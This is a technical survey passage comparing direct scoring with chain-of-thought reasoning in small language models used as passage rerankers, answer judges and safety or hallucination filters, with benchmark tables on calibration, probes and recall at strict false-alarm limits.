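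Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained two rerankers from each Qwen2.5 model they used, on about 386,000 examples. One learned only the labels, and the other was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to write a chain of thought before the label. The table gives average NDCG@10 on MS MARCO, which has ordinary web searches, and on BRIGHT, whose queries take some reasoning to match to a passage.

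| Model size | MS MARCO, direct → chain | BRIGHT, direct → chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 61.3 → 55.9 | 19.0 → 15.6 |
| 3B | 61.5 → 57.8 | 24.6 → 23.6 |
| 7B | 62.4 → 57.4 | 31.0 → 27.8 |

Direct rerankers outperformed reasoning ones at every model size, even on the benchmark built to require reasoning. On one set of web searches, the direct 7B reranker scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning one scored almost none in that range. The reasoning reranker scored 29.0% of passages above 0.9, compared with 19.7% for the direct one.

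Reasoning can make a reranker nearly certain about a borderline passage. In one example, the query asks how to help a jammed finger, and the passage compares jammed and broken fingers, mentioning in passing that a splint can treat both. The direct reranker scored the passage 0.374. The reasoning reranker correctly described it as "somewhat relevant" in its chain, but noted that it had to choose between relevant and not relevant, and answered "true" with a score of 0.999.

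Averaging the scores from eight sampled chains lowered this passage's score to 0.877. It also raised the 7B reranker by 1.8 points on MS MARCO, to 59.2, and by 2.9 points on BRIGHT, to 30.7. Relying on a single chain therefore accounts for nearly all of the 3.2-point deficit on BRIGHT but only about a third of the five-point deficit on MS MARCO, where something else must contribute. The direct reranker also classified better on MS MARCO, with higher precision and F1 on all five sets of searches. But classification cannot fully explain the gap, because the reasoning reranker ranked better when made to skip its reasoning, even though it mostly classified worse.

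#### Three attempted repairs

A better-trained chain might avoid these problems. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, confirmed the gap on models of up to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, and then tried three repairs on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters:

- reinforcement learning, which rewarded the reranker for reaching the correct verdict;
- finer labels, with a relevance grade from 0 to 4 alongside the true/false verdict;
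- a separate scorer, which received the query, the passage and the finished chain and wrote only the verdict.

The table gives NDCG@10 for the 8B model with two of the repairs. DL19 and DL20 are two of the sets of web searches.

| Qwen3-8B | DL19 | DL20 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.2 | 69.1 | 23.5 |
| Chain | 66.4 | 62.0 | 19.8 |
| Chain, reinforcement learning | 70.3 | 66.9 | 20.8 |
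| Chain, separate scorer | 67.4 | 61.2 | 21.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised classification accuracy to at least the level of direct scoring in eight of nine combinations of model size and dataset. Ranking remained worse than direct scoring's in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. This is possible because classification depends only on which side of the threshold a passage falls, while ranking also depends on the order of passages on the same side.

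Some of the remaining gaps are too small to be reliable evidence. The 0.3-point gap is between two 14B models on DL19, where the direct model's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across random seeds. However, that gap probably understates the direct model's lead, because the model scored 69.9 in that run but averaged 71.9 over three seeds. The gaps on DL20, which range from 1.5 to 2.9 points, are firmer evidence.

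Finer labels helped rerankers both with and without chain-of-thought. On DL19, the 8B model with chain-of-thought rose from 64.2 to 68.9, and the direct model from 71.2 to 73.3. Even with finer labels, direct scoring stayed ahead by 2.0 to 11.3 points on the two sets of web searches.

The results above all come from rerankers trained on many thousands of labels. Without such training, chain-of-thought sometimes produced better rankings than direct scoring. Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.3 on BRIGHT with chain-of-thought and 11.1 without it, and Qwen3-8B scored 50.3 on DL20 with it and 45.9 without. Training improved direct scoring more, presumably because the model learned from the labels what a middling score should mean.

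### Does written text lose information?

Chen and colleagues propose that the written chain of thought is an information bottleneck. While a model reads a passage, it represents relevance as continuous numbers in its hidden state. To reason in text, it has to turn those numbers into phrases such as "somewhat relevant", which cover a wide range of cases. The argument resembles the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

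To test this, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write its label, then a rationale, then the label again. Ranking by the probability of the first label gave an NDCG@10 of 72.7 on DL19, and ranking by the second gave 68.2. The score also fell on DL20 (69.2 to 66.0) and BRIGHT (22.0 to 19.5). Because the two labels were the same word in the same response, they attribute the drop to the rationale between them.

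The test is flawed because the model can copy its first label when it writes the second. Copying would make the second score sharp even if the rationale lost no information. Replacing the rationale with neutral filler would show how much of the drop comes from copying.

The theorem does not strictly apply either, because the query and passage are still in the model's context when it gives its final verdict. The model could in principle use them to produce a graded score. The evidence suggests that these models usually don't, though no mathematical limit prevents it. Chen and colleagues call their account heuristic and leave open whether other architectures or training methods could narrow the gap.

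Training may explain this pattern. A reranker trained only on labels minimises its error by giving intermediate probabilities to similar passages when some are relevant and others are not. When a reranker is trained on reasoning chains, each label follows text that already states it, so the best prediction at the verdict is almost always to give that label a probability close to 1.

If this is right, changing what the model learns at the verdict should help, and Yaldiz and colleagues found that it does. During reinforcement learning, they trained the model to give its verdict high probability after correct chains and to spread probability evenly over the options after wrong ones. On the safe/unsafe data, this reduced the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 10.7–12.2 points to 7.1–8.7, with about the same accuracy. Models trained to give only a verdict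 still had the lowest error, 3.5–5.3 points. So a model that writes a chain can still give a graded score, although better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking.

### Reading the judgement from inside the model

If the hidden state holds more information than the text, researchers can try to read it directly. They run the judge on a set of items, record its hidden states and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the right verdict from them. The judge stays unchanged and generates no text. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. It locates a compact "latent evaluator" in the middle and later layers of several models, and finds that a judge's reliability also depends on how the model turns that internal judgement into the output word.

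*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with probes in models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models judged solutions to mathematical and scientific problems on five qualities, such as logic and factual accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3 supplied the labels. In separating good solutions from poor ones, Qwen3-1.7B had an average F1 of about 52 when prompted for a verdict and about 81 with a probe. Qwen3-0.6B averaged about 52 when prompted and about 78 with a probe.

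These gains have serious limits. The probes were trained to match DeepSeek-V3's judgments, while the prompted judges had no such training. The smallest test sets had only 17 items, so a single verdict could change the score by about six points. The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. When the 1.7B model's probes were trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse, their average F1 fell to about 46. The labels were balanced so that 60% of solutions counted as poor, so a classifier that called every solution poor would have scored 45.

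*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examines when probes are worth using, testing 50 judges from 21 model families on eight sets of answer pairs. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, while probes were right 84.6% of the time. Much of the probes' accuracy came from superficial features, since always preferring the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and similar features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes therefore detected some real information about quality that was missing from the verdicts.

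The advantage was largest where length predicted the right answer. It disappeared where length did not, and on two tasks in which judges graded one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram add that finding a judgement in the hidden states does not prove that the judge used it.

A probe takes little compute to run but needs some preparation. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses probes to estimate how uncertain a judge is, and notes that they require access to the judge's middle layers and a set of labelled verdicts, and may need retraining whenever the judge changes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses similar probes to produce fine-grained ratings. It also derives ratings from the judge's output probabilities, which are easier to obtain.

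Probes are unlikely to replace thinking on problems that a judge has to work out. On JudgeBench, where one of two similar answers contains a subtle error, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes scored between 54.0% and 54.8%, and the ordinary verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, scored 54.5%. Thinking raised Subramanian's Qwen3.5-4B judge from 65.6% to 84.0% on the same benchmark. The judges differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. The contrast is probably because a probe can only detect a judgement the model has already formed while reading. If the judge has to redo a calculation to find the error, there is no result to detect until it has done the calculation.

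## Safety and hallucination checks where false alarms are costly

Nearly all the traffic a safety filter screens is harmless, so false alarms can far outnumber correct detections, and each false alarm turns away an honest user. In checks for hallucination (claims that the source text does not support), each false alarm makes the system rewrite a correct answer. Operators of such checks often want a false positive rate of 1% or less. At that limit, thinking can make a model catch fewer real problems even when it improves the model's overall accuracy.

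### One model, two answers

The main evidence is a study from Apple. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared thinking on and off in three groups of models:

- ordinary models without further training: Llama-3-1B and 8B, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters;
- three reasoning models, all well above the small range: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32B distillation of DeepSeek-R1;
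- fine-tuned models: a Llama-3-8B that the researchers trained on safety data, and Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, which specialise in detecting hallucinations.

The safety task used nine test sets, four of user prompts and five of model responses. The hallucination task used the six sets in HaluBench, where the model sees a question, a source passage and an answer, and decides whether the passage supports the answer. In both modes, the software wrote the start of the answer up to the label, and the researchers used token-probability scores with a default threshold of 0.5.

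The table gives the results for the small models, in percent, averaged over the test sets.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, off → on | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | safety | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | safety | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | safety | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | safety | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 |
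| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | safety | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 |
| Llama-3-1B | hallucination | 58.0 → 55.4 | 3.0 → 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | hallucination | 67.2 → 73.1 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hallucination | 75.7 → 79.1 | 46.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hallucination | 78.8 → 80.3 | 46.1 → 38.0 |
| Lynx-8B | hallucination | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 |

Thinking raised accuracy in eight of the ten rows and lowered recall at the 1% limit in all ten. Recall also fell for every larger model. The losses varied widely. The drop from 40.0% to 13.8% is the largest in the study, while two of the small models lost only about two points on safety.

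Lynx-8B shows the answer reversing as the limit on false alarms is relaxed.

| Highest false positive rate allowed | Recall, thinking off | Recall, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| 3% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| 15% | 71.6% | 77.9% |

The fine-tuned safety model follows a different pattern. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its direct scores were still well ahead of its scores with thinking on (62.6% against 46.0%), and they separated safe from unsafe messages better across all thresholds (an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.855). Its lower accuracy with thinking off is therefore largely due to where the threshold is set. On the 1,680 prompts in OpenAI Moderation, the model was right 66.6% of the time with thinking off and 81.4% with it on. The published rates imply that raising the direct threshold until only 5% of safe prompts set off an alarm would bring accuracy with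 thinking off to about 89%. The default threshold may suit direct answers badly because the model's training examples all had reasoning before the label.

### False alarms among 10,000 safe messages

Suppose the fine-tuned safety model screens 10,000 safe and 100 unsafe messages, and its average rates on the test sets hold for this traffic.

| Threshold | False alarms | Unsafe messages caught, thinking off | Unsafe messages caught, thinking on |
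|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% limit | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 1% limit | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| 3% limit | 300 | 55 | 32 |
| 5% limit | 500 | 63 | 46 |
| Default, thinking on | 1,530 | – | 77 |

At the default threshold, the thinking model catches 77 of the 100 unsafe messages but raises about 20 false alarms for each one it catches. At the 1% limit, the model raises about seven false alarms per catch with thinking on and about two and a half with it off. Chegini and colleagues don't report a default false positive rate for this model with thinking off, so the last row is incomplete.

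The reported default counts for Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning show fewer false alarms with thinking on. The direct model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe messages. Thinking cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453. Accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, so at this test size the thinking model must have missed roughly 1,000 more unsafe messages. Thinking made the model more lenient, so an operator who has only the written verdict, with no score to set a threshold on, would get fewer false alarms from this model with thinking on but would miss more unsafe messages.

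### Doubtful errors become certain ones

Thinking lowers recall under a strict limit on false alarms because scores become more extreme once a chain of thought has settled on a verdict. Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model give its verdict there, and recorded the probability of "unsafe". On one safe prompt, Llama-3-8B's probability rose from 9% to 99%. When they averaged these curves over all the false alarms for several models, the probability of the wrong label rose steadily towards 100% in both tasks.

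These averages include only messages that the model ended up flagging wrongly, so the curves were bound to end high. With reasoning, Llama-3-8B cleared 705 safe messages that it had previously flagged and newly flagged only 63, so reasoning doesn't generally push safe messages towards "unsafe". But it does make the model more confident in its remaining errors. With thinking off, the fine-tuned model gave many of its wrong verdicts a score between 0.3 and 0.7, and an operator can screen those out by raising the threshold. With thinking on, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

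### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence as part of its answer, for example "unsafe, 92". Chegini and colleagues compared these stated scores with token-probability scores on the safety sets, using the same prompt for both. They used QwQ-32B, which is larger than the models this report counts as small. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Score | Thinking off | Thinking on |
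|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The two scores mostly rank messages in a similar order, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But stated confidence takes few distinct values. If the model labels 3% of safe messages "unsafe, 95", the operator must either accept all of those false alarms or set the threshold above 95 and miss every unsafe message with the same number. On five of the nine sets with thinking off, and on four with it on, no threshold within the false-alarm limit caught anything.

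Thinking made stated confidence more useful and token probabilities less useful, so the two are nearly equal with thinking on. An operator without access to token probabilities therefore has some reason to turn thinking on. It is not yet known whether stated confidence is as useful in small models as it is in QwQ-32B.

### Averaging the two modes

Running the model in both modes and averaging the two scores was the remedy that worked best in the study. Suppose two messages both score 0.99 after reasoning, but 0.90 and 0.40 when the model answers directly. Their averages are about 0.95 and 0.70, so the operator can tell them apart again. When the thinking scores are nearly all 0 or 1, averaging amounts to sorting messages by the thinking verdict and then by the direct score.

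On the safety task, the averaged score for the four small models without fine-tuning had about the same recall at 1% as the direct score, ranging from 1.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher. Its accuracy was at most one point below that of the better mode. For an operator who cares only about the strict limit, averaging gains almost nothing over direct answering and requires generating the reasoning as well. Averaging is more attractive when the same score must also give good everyday accuracy.

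Asking for certainty in the prompt is an easier fix, but only a partial one. Chegini and colleagues told two of the large reasoning models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. With thinking on, recall at a 1% false-positive rate on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Direct answering was still generally better at this limit. The study did not try averaging over several sampled chains, which recovered part of the lost ranking quality in passage reranking.

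### An exception: CovidQA

On CovidQA, one of the hallucination sets, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers at the 1% limit with thinking on and only 26.6% with it off. Averaging the modes raised the share caught to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues attribute the thinking mode's advantage to its low false alarm rate of 2.4% at the default threshold, which meant that only a handful of errors had to be removed to reach 1%.

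Lynx-8B's results support this account. With thinking, its default false positive rate on CovidQA was 4.2%. When false positives were limited to 1%, it did worse with thinking than without (57.4% against 68.8%), but at a 3% limit, much closer to its default, it did far better (93.6% against 75.0%). It is therefore useful for operators to first check a thinking model's default false positive rate on their own traffic, because sharp scores do little damage if that rate is already near the limit.

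Small models seldom reach that point. Among those in the study, only Qwen2.5-14B caught more hallucinations on CovidQA with thinking than without it at a 1% false-alarm rate (61.2% against 50.4%). Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B caught fewer.

### How few messages set a 1% threshold

Some of these test sets contain so few safe prompts that one or two of them determine the result. The published rates imply that AegisSafetyTest has 127 safe prompts, so a 1% limit on the false positive rate allows only one false positive. The second-highest score among the safe prompts then sets the threshold. If the prompts are a random sample of real traffic, the true false positive rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.3%.

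XSTest has 368 safe responses, which are meant to look alarming, and 78 unsafe ones, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows three. At its default threshold, the fine-tuned model with thinking caught 76 of the 78 unsafe responses. At the 1% limit it caught none, compared with 61 with thinking off, because at least four safe responses scored as high as the highest-scoring unsafe one.

A few wrong labels could produce such a collapse. If four responses labeled "safe" are really unsafe, a model that correctly flags them with near certainty uses up its whole allowance of false alarms. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had three people re-label cases where their model disagreed with the benchmarks. On the corrected labels, the model's average F1 for harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. The new score is biased in the model's favor, since the annotators saw its explanations and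 looked only at its apparent errors, but the result suggests that many of the labels are debatable.

Small samples do not, however, explain why direct answering did better than thinking. ToxicChat has about 2,490 safe prompts, so a 1% false positive rate allows 24 false alarms. At that limit, the fine-tuned model's recall was 63.0% with thinking off and 27.3% with it on. Direct answering also did better on all nine safety sets. An operator choosing a threshold would need about 10,000 harmless messages to bring the standard error of a 1% false positive rate down to 0.1 percentage points.

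### Guard models built to reason

Developers have built guard models (models that screen a chatbot's prompts and responses) that reason before every verdict. *ThinkGuard* (2025) gives the usual argument for this design, which is that a guard model that decides in a single pass misses hidden or implicit risks and cannot explain its verdicts.

GuardReasoner is the best known of the small safety models that reason before giving a verdict, with versions of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with the correct labels and had it write reasoning that led to them. They then trained Llama models to produce the reasoning followed by the verdicts. In a second stage, they sampled several outputs per example and, where some were right and some wrong, trained the model to prefer the right ones. Examples the model usually got wrong received extra weight. The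 8B version reached an average F1 of 84.1 over three tasks, compared with 78.6 for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting.

A benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to performance under a strict limit on false positives. The 8B model that Chegini and colleagues trained on the same data had 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false positive rate. On a test set that is half unsafe, these rates give an F1 of 80%. On a set of 10,000 safe and 100 unsafe messages, they give an F1 of 9%. One of GuardReasoner's benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, contains only harmful prompts, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms.

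The F1 gain from reasoning is also in doubt. When Liu and colleagues trained on labels alone, average F1 was 74.7 at 1B and 67.5 at 8B, against 81.0 and 83.3 after the first stage of reasoning training. The label-only baseline got worse as the model grew, which suggests a fault in its training. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-1B with the same corpus, and both label-only and reasoning training scored 81.4. Na trained for only one pass over the data and updated only a small share of the weights, but the label-only model nearly matched the released GuardReasoner-1B (82.1). Na also found that sampling the reasoning again changed the final verdict on only 5% of inputs, which would explain why the reasoning adds so little.

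The same study provides a second comparison at a 1% false positive rate, in which a reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful items and LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that generates no text, caught 44.8%. Their F1 scores were within a point of each other. The two are different kinds of model, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. But the figures are close to Apple's 13.8% and 40.0%, and they confirm that models with similar F1 scores can catch very different shares of harmful items when few false alarms are allowed.

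Several newer guards let the user switch reasoning on or off, which gives a cleaner comparison. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) describes a Llama-3.1-8B guard trained at NVIDIA on examples with and without reasoning. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an 8B guard for Taiwanese Mandarin on 400 prompts. The Ollama page for IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, released in April 2026, gives balanced accuracy for detecting unsupported answers with reasoning on and off.

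| Guard | Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 8B | standard safety sets (F1) | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| NVIDIA, 8B | custom policies (F1) | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Breeze Guard, 8B | Taiwanese Mandarin prompts (F1) | 86 | 84 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, 8B | unsupported answers (balanced accuracy) | 76.0 | 76.4 |

Thinking makes almost no difference on familiar categories of harm. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) similarly reports that a label-only guard and a reasoning guard perform about equally well when the guards also process images.

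The case for thinking is strongest when a guard must apply a policy it has never seen. Most of the NVIDIA guard's gain on custom policies came from CoSA, a benchmark whose rules can contradict the guard's training, for instance by permitting slurs in a game. Thinking raised F1 there from 83.2 to 86.5, a gain of about three times the standard deviation between runs. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guards to enforce user-written rules and found an F1 difference of 1.3 points between the modes. Policies in the test set had a median of ten rules, and applying that many to a long conversation involves more steps than recognising a threat. On RewardBench's Safety category, by contrast, a short rubric helped small judges more than thinking did, but that rubric nearly stated the answer.

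Breeze Guard also gained 8 points of F1 on scams with thinking, though it lost 2 points overall. Its 200 harmful prompts are split across six categories, so a few verdicts could account for the gain on scams. With 200 harmless prompts, a 1% limit would allow only two false alarms. All of these comparisons of the two modes use F1 or balanced accuracy, so they don't show whether the advantage on new policies would hold under a strict limit on false alarms.

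## How small a model can be and still gain

In *SLMJury*, where judges checked solutions against a reference answer, reasoning helped the smallest judges most and slightly hurt the largest. This seems to contradict Jayarao and colleagues' finding on RewardBench that a 0.6-billion-parameter model was too weak to judge hard pairs, even with thinking on.

Both results can be right, because a gain in accuracy can have several causes. A weak model has more room to improve. It may also reject nearly everything by default, or fail to give its verdict in the required format. Reasoning can fix either problem without making the model much better at judging.

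### Gains by model size

The table gives accuracy over all eight *SLMJury* datasets. The Qwen3 judges reasoned in thinking mode, and the others were prompted to reason.

| Judge | Quick verdict | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | +22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.8% | 81.8% | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | -3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.9% | 79.9% | +6.0 |
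| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% | 76.9% | -0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | -1.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | -1.6 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.2% | 87.6% | -0.6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% | -2.4 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the benefit shrinks steadily as the models get larger and becomes a small loss at 8 billion parameters. Much of this is because the larger models have less room to improve. No judge scored above 89.6% in either setting, so one that starts at 89% can hardly gain. The four judges with fewer than two billion parameters all closed between a third and a half of the gap between their starting score and 89.6%. On RewardBench, where even Qwen3-4B had much more room to improve, the gain stayed at about ten points at every size.

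Headroom also helps explain why Qwen2.5-7B gained so much. Its quick verdicts were excellent on mathematics but poor on the multiple-choice datasets, and the researchers suspect that the model's training concentrated too heavily on mathematics. On ARC-Easy it scored 60.8%, although approving every solution would have scored 85.1%, so it must have rejected at least 28% of the correct solutions. With reasoning it scored 85.9%.

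Llama-3.1-8B had more room to improve than Qwen3-4B, but reasoning lowered its accuracy on all eight datasets. The largest drop was on WinoGrande, from 91.6% to 75.5%. All five Qwen3 judges improved on WinoGrande, which suggests that the kind of reasoning matters as well as the size of the model.

### What a score below 50% means

A judge that flips a coin is right about half the time on a two-way task, whatever the mix of cases. A score well below 50% therefore has another cause, usually that the judge leans towards one verdict and the test contains many cases of the other kind, or that the software can't read some of the verdicts.

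Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, provide a clear example of such a lean. They tested whether models can perform exact operations on letters, such as recognising a palindrome, a word that reads the same backwards. Answering directly and without examples, Qwen3.5-2B recognised only 43.0% of the English palindromes but correctly rejected 96.5% of the other words. Its accuracy would depend heavily on the mix of words:

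| Share of palindromes in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% (the actual test) | 70% |
| 90% | 48% |

The model is equally good at spotting palindromes in every row. In the last row it does worse than chance because it outputs "no" too often, even though it can partly tell palindromes from other words.

Llama-3.2-1B had the same problem in *SLMJury*. About 2,350 of the 2,638 GSM8K solutions it judged were correct, but its quick verdicts were right on only 832. It therefore approved at most 35% of the correct solutions. Approving 26% of all the solutions at random would have given the same accuracy.

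Comparing both of the smallest judges with a rule that approves everything shows what reasoning changed.

| Dataset | Approve everything | Llama-3.2-1B, quick → reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B, quick → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 31.5% → 74.9% | 89.2% → 95.1% |
| GSM-Plus | 69.7% | 39.6% → 67.5% | 72.1% → 84.0% |
| MATH | 63.4% | 42.8% → 58.6% | 65.5% → 81.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 85.1% | 48.0% → 80.5% | 85.1% → 80.5% |
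| ARC-Challenge | 80.7% | 45.9% → 77.7% | 80.5% → 76.2% |
| HellaSwag | 61.4% | 46.2% → 60.6% | 56.5% → 62.7% |
| WinoGrande | 73.0% | 48.6% → 70.5% | 72.8% → 80.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 60.2% | 46.7% → 58.9% | 58.6% → 68.9% |
| All | 68.4% | 43.2% → 65.5% | 67.9% → 76.4% |

Llama-3.2-1B gained the most in the study, but its accuracy only rose from far below to slightly below what approving everything would achieve, and it remained below that baseline on every dataset. The model may have learned something from the solutions, but its accuracy gives an operator no reason to use it.

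Qwen3-0.6B gained less than half as much, but its gain is better evidence that thinking helps. Without thinking, its scores almost match the rule of approving every solution on most datasets, so it probably approved nearly everything. With thinking, it beat that rule by 14 points on GSM-Plus and 18 on MATH, which it could only do by catching wrong solutions. A 0.6-billion-parameter model can therefore benefit from thinking, at least when it has the right answer to compare with.

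### Unreadable verdicts

Very small models often fail to give their verdict in the required form. With a limit of ten tokens, a judge that starts with a preamble may be cut off before its verdict. *SLMJury* gives no credit for an unreadable verdict, so reasoning could appear to improve a model's judgement when it only gives the model room to finish its answer.

Better formatting accounts for little of Llama-3.2-1B's gain from reasoning. The software could read 94.0% of its verdicts without reasoning and 97.4% with it. Among readable verdicts, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 67.3%, so formatting explains only about one point of the 22.4-point overall gain. For Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning reduced the share of readable verdicts from 98.1% to 95.3%. Its accuracy rose by 10.9 points among readable verdicts, compared with 8.5 points overall.

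The same thing happened on RewardBench. The last column below assumes that Jayarao and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as errors.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy, thinking off → on | Unreadable verdicts, off → on | Accuracy among readable verdicts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 6.7% → 6.6% | 68.6% → 88.9% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% → 46.6% | 3.6% → 7.0% | 46.2% → 50.1% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 2.8% → 4.3% | 49.1% → 50.3% |
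| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 7.5% → 13.9% | 55.7% → 81.7% |

The 19-point gains on Chat and Reasoning are therefore not due to better formatting. The same study confirms this for Reasoning. When the direct judge was given five solved examples, all its verdicts were readable, but its accuracy on Reasoning was still only 49.5%.

Jayarao and colleagues describe the model as worse than random on Chat Hard and Safety. With thinking on, unreadable verdicts can account for the whole shortfall, since the readable ones are right almost exactly half the time. A judge that always chose the first answer would also be right half the time, because the study showed every pair in both orders. Either way, even with thinking on, the model could not tell the better answer from the worse one.

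### What the smallest judges lack

Qwen3-0.6B seems to fail on Chat Hard and Safety partly because it can't apply information that is already in the prompt. Missing knowledge, which thinking can't supply, may also contribute, but adding knowledge to the prompt didn't help much, at least with thinking off. Rubrics helped Qwen3-4B a lot on Safety, but Qwen3-0.6B scored 44.0% with them, lower than without them. Reference answers also helped the larger model but slightly lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy on Reasoning. Seven examples helped the 0.6B model more on Safety, raising its score to 58.0%.

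*SLMJury* suggests that thinking can help a small model use a reference answer when the task is simple. Qwen3-0.6B barely used the reference in its quick verdicts but did use it after reasoning. However, matching a final answer to a known one takes much less skill than using a reference to compare two long replies. On SummEval, where judges grade summaries from 1 to 5, Qwen3-0.6B's grades had a correlation of only 0.05 with those of human experts, even with reasoning. The correlation was 0.22 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.43 for Qwen3-4B.

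More deliberation didn't make up for the models' lack of ability. *SLMJury* also had three copies of the same model debate each verdict for up to five rounds. Compared with one copy reasoning alone, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.6% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 65.5% to 63.0% for Llama-3.2-1B. When copies of Qwen3-4B began a debate in disagreement, a copy with the correct verdict abandoned it after debating the others in 35 to 40% of cases.

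Moving to a slightly larger model usually helps more than turning on thinking. Qwen3-1.7B answering directly beat Qwen3-0.6B with thinking in *SLMJury* (84.1% against 76.4%) and on the RewardBench average (67.6% against 62.0%). The exception is RewardBench's Reasoning category, where the smaller model with thinking was ahead by 4.5 points. The 0.6B model failed on Safety and Chat Hard. Qwen3-1.7B was well above chance on Safety in both modes, but on Chat Hard only with thinking.

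### Above the small range

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, found a similar pattern with model size in judges that handle both images and text. For each question about an image, the judge compared two answers on one criterion at a time, such as completeness or freedom from invented details. The benchmark has 1,000 of these judgements on open-ended tasks and 425 on reasoning tasks. The table gives the average accuracy over the criteria.

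| Judge | Open-ended tasks, off → on | Reasoning tasks, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1% → 61.0% | 62.0% → 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2% → 60.6% | 56.9% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5% → 64.9% | 71.4% → 73.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4% → 65.1% | 71.4% → 69.8% |

The evidence for the smaller models is weaker than it appears in the table. The largest gains come from Qwen3-VL, but its thinking and non-thinking versions were trained separately, so thinking may not be the only cause. InternVL3.5 lets the user switch thinking on and off, but its gains at 8 billion parameters are small, and chance could explain much of them. The prompt also asked every judge to justify its choice before giving it, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning.

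Thinking helped more clearly when the criteria conflicted, for example when one answer was more complete but the other contained less invented material. In open-ended cases with such a conflict, InternVL3.5-8B chose different answers on different criteria 44.7% of the time without thinking and 62.1% with it. Erratic choices could also raise this figure, but thinking increased the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which both verdicts were correct, from 25.0% to 32.3%. InternVL3.5-38B chose different answers in 61.7% of the conflict cases without thinking and barely improved with it.

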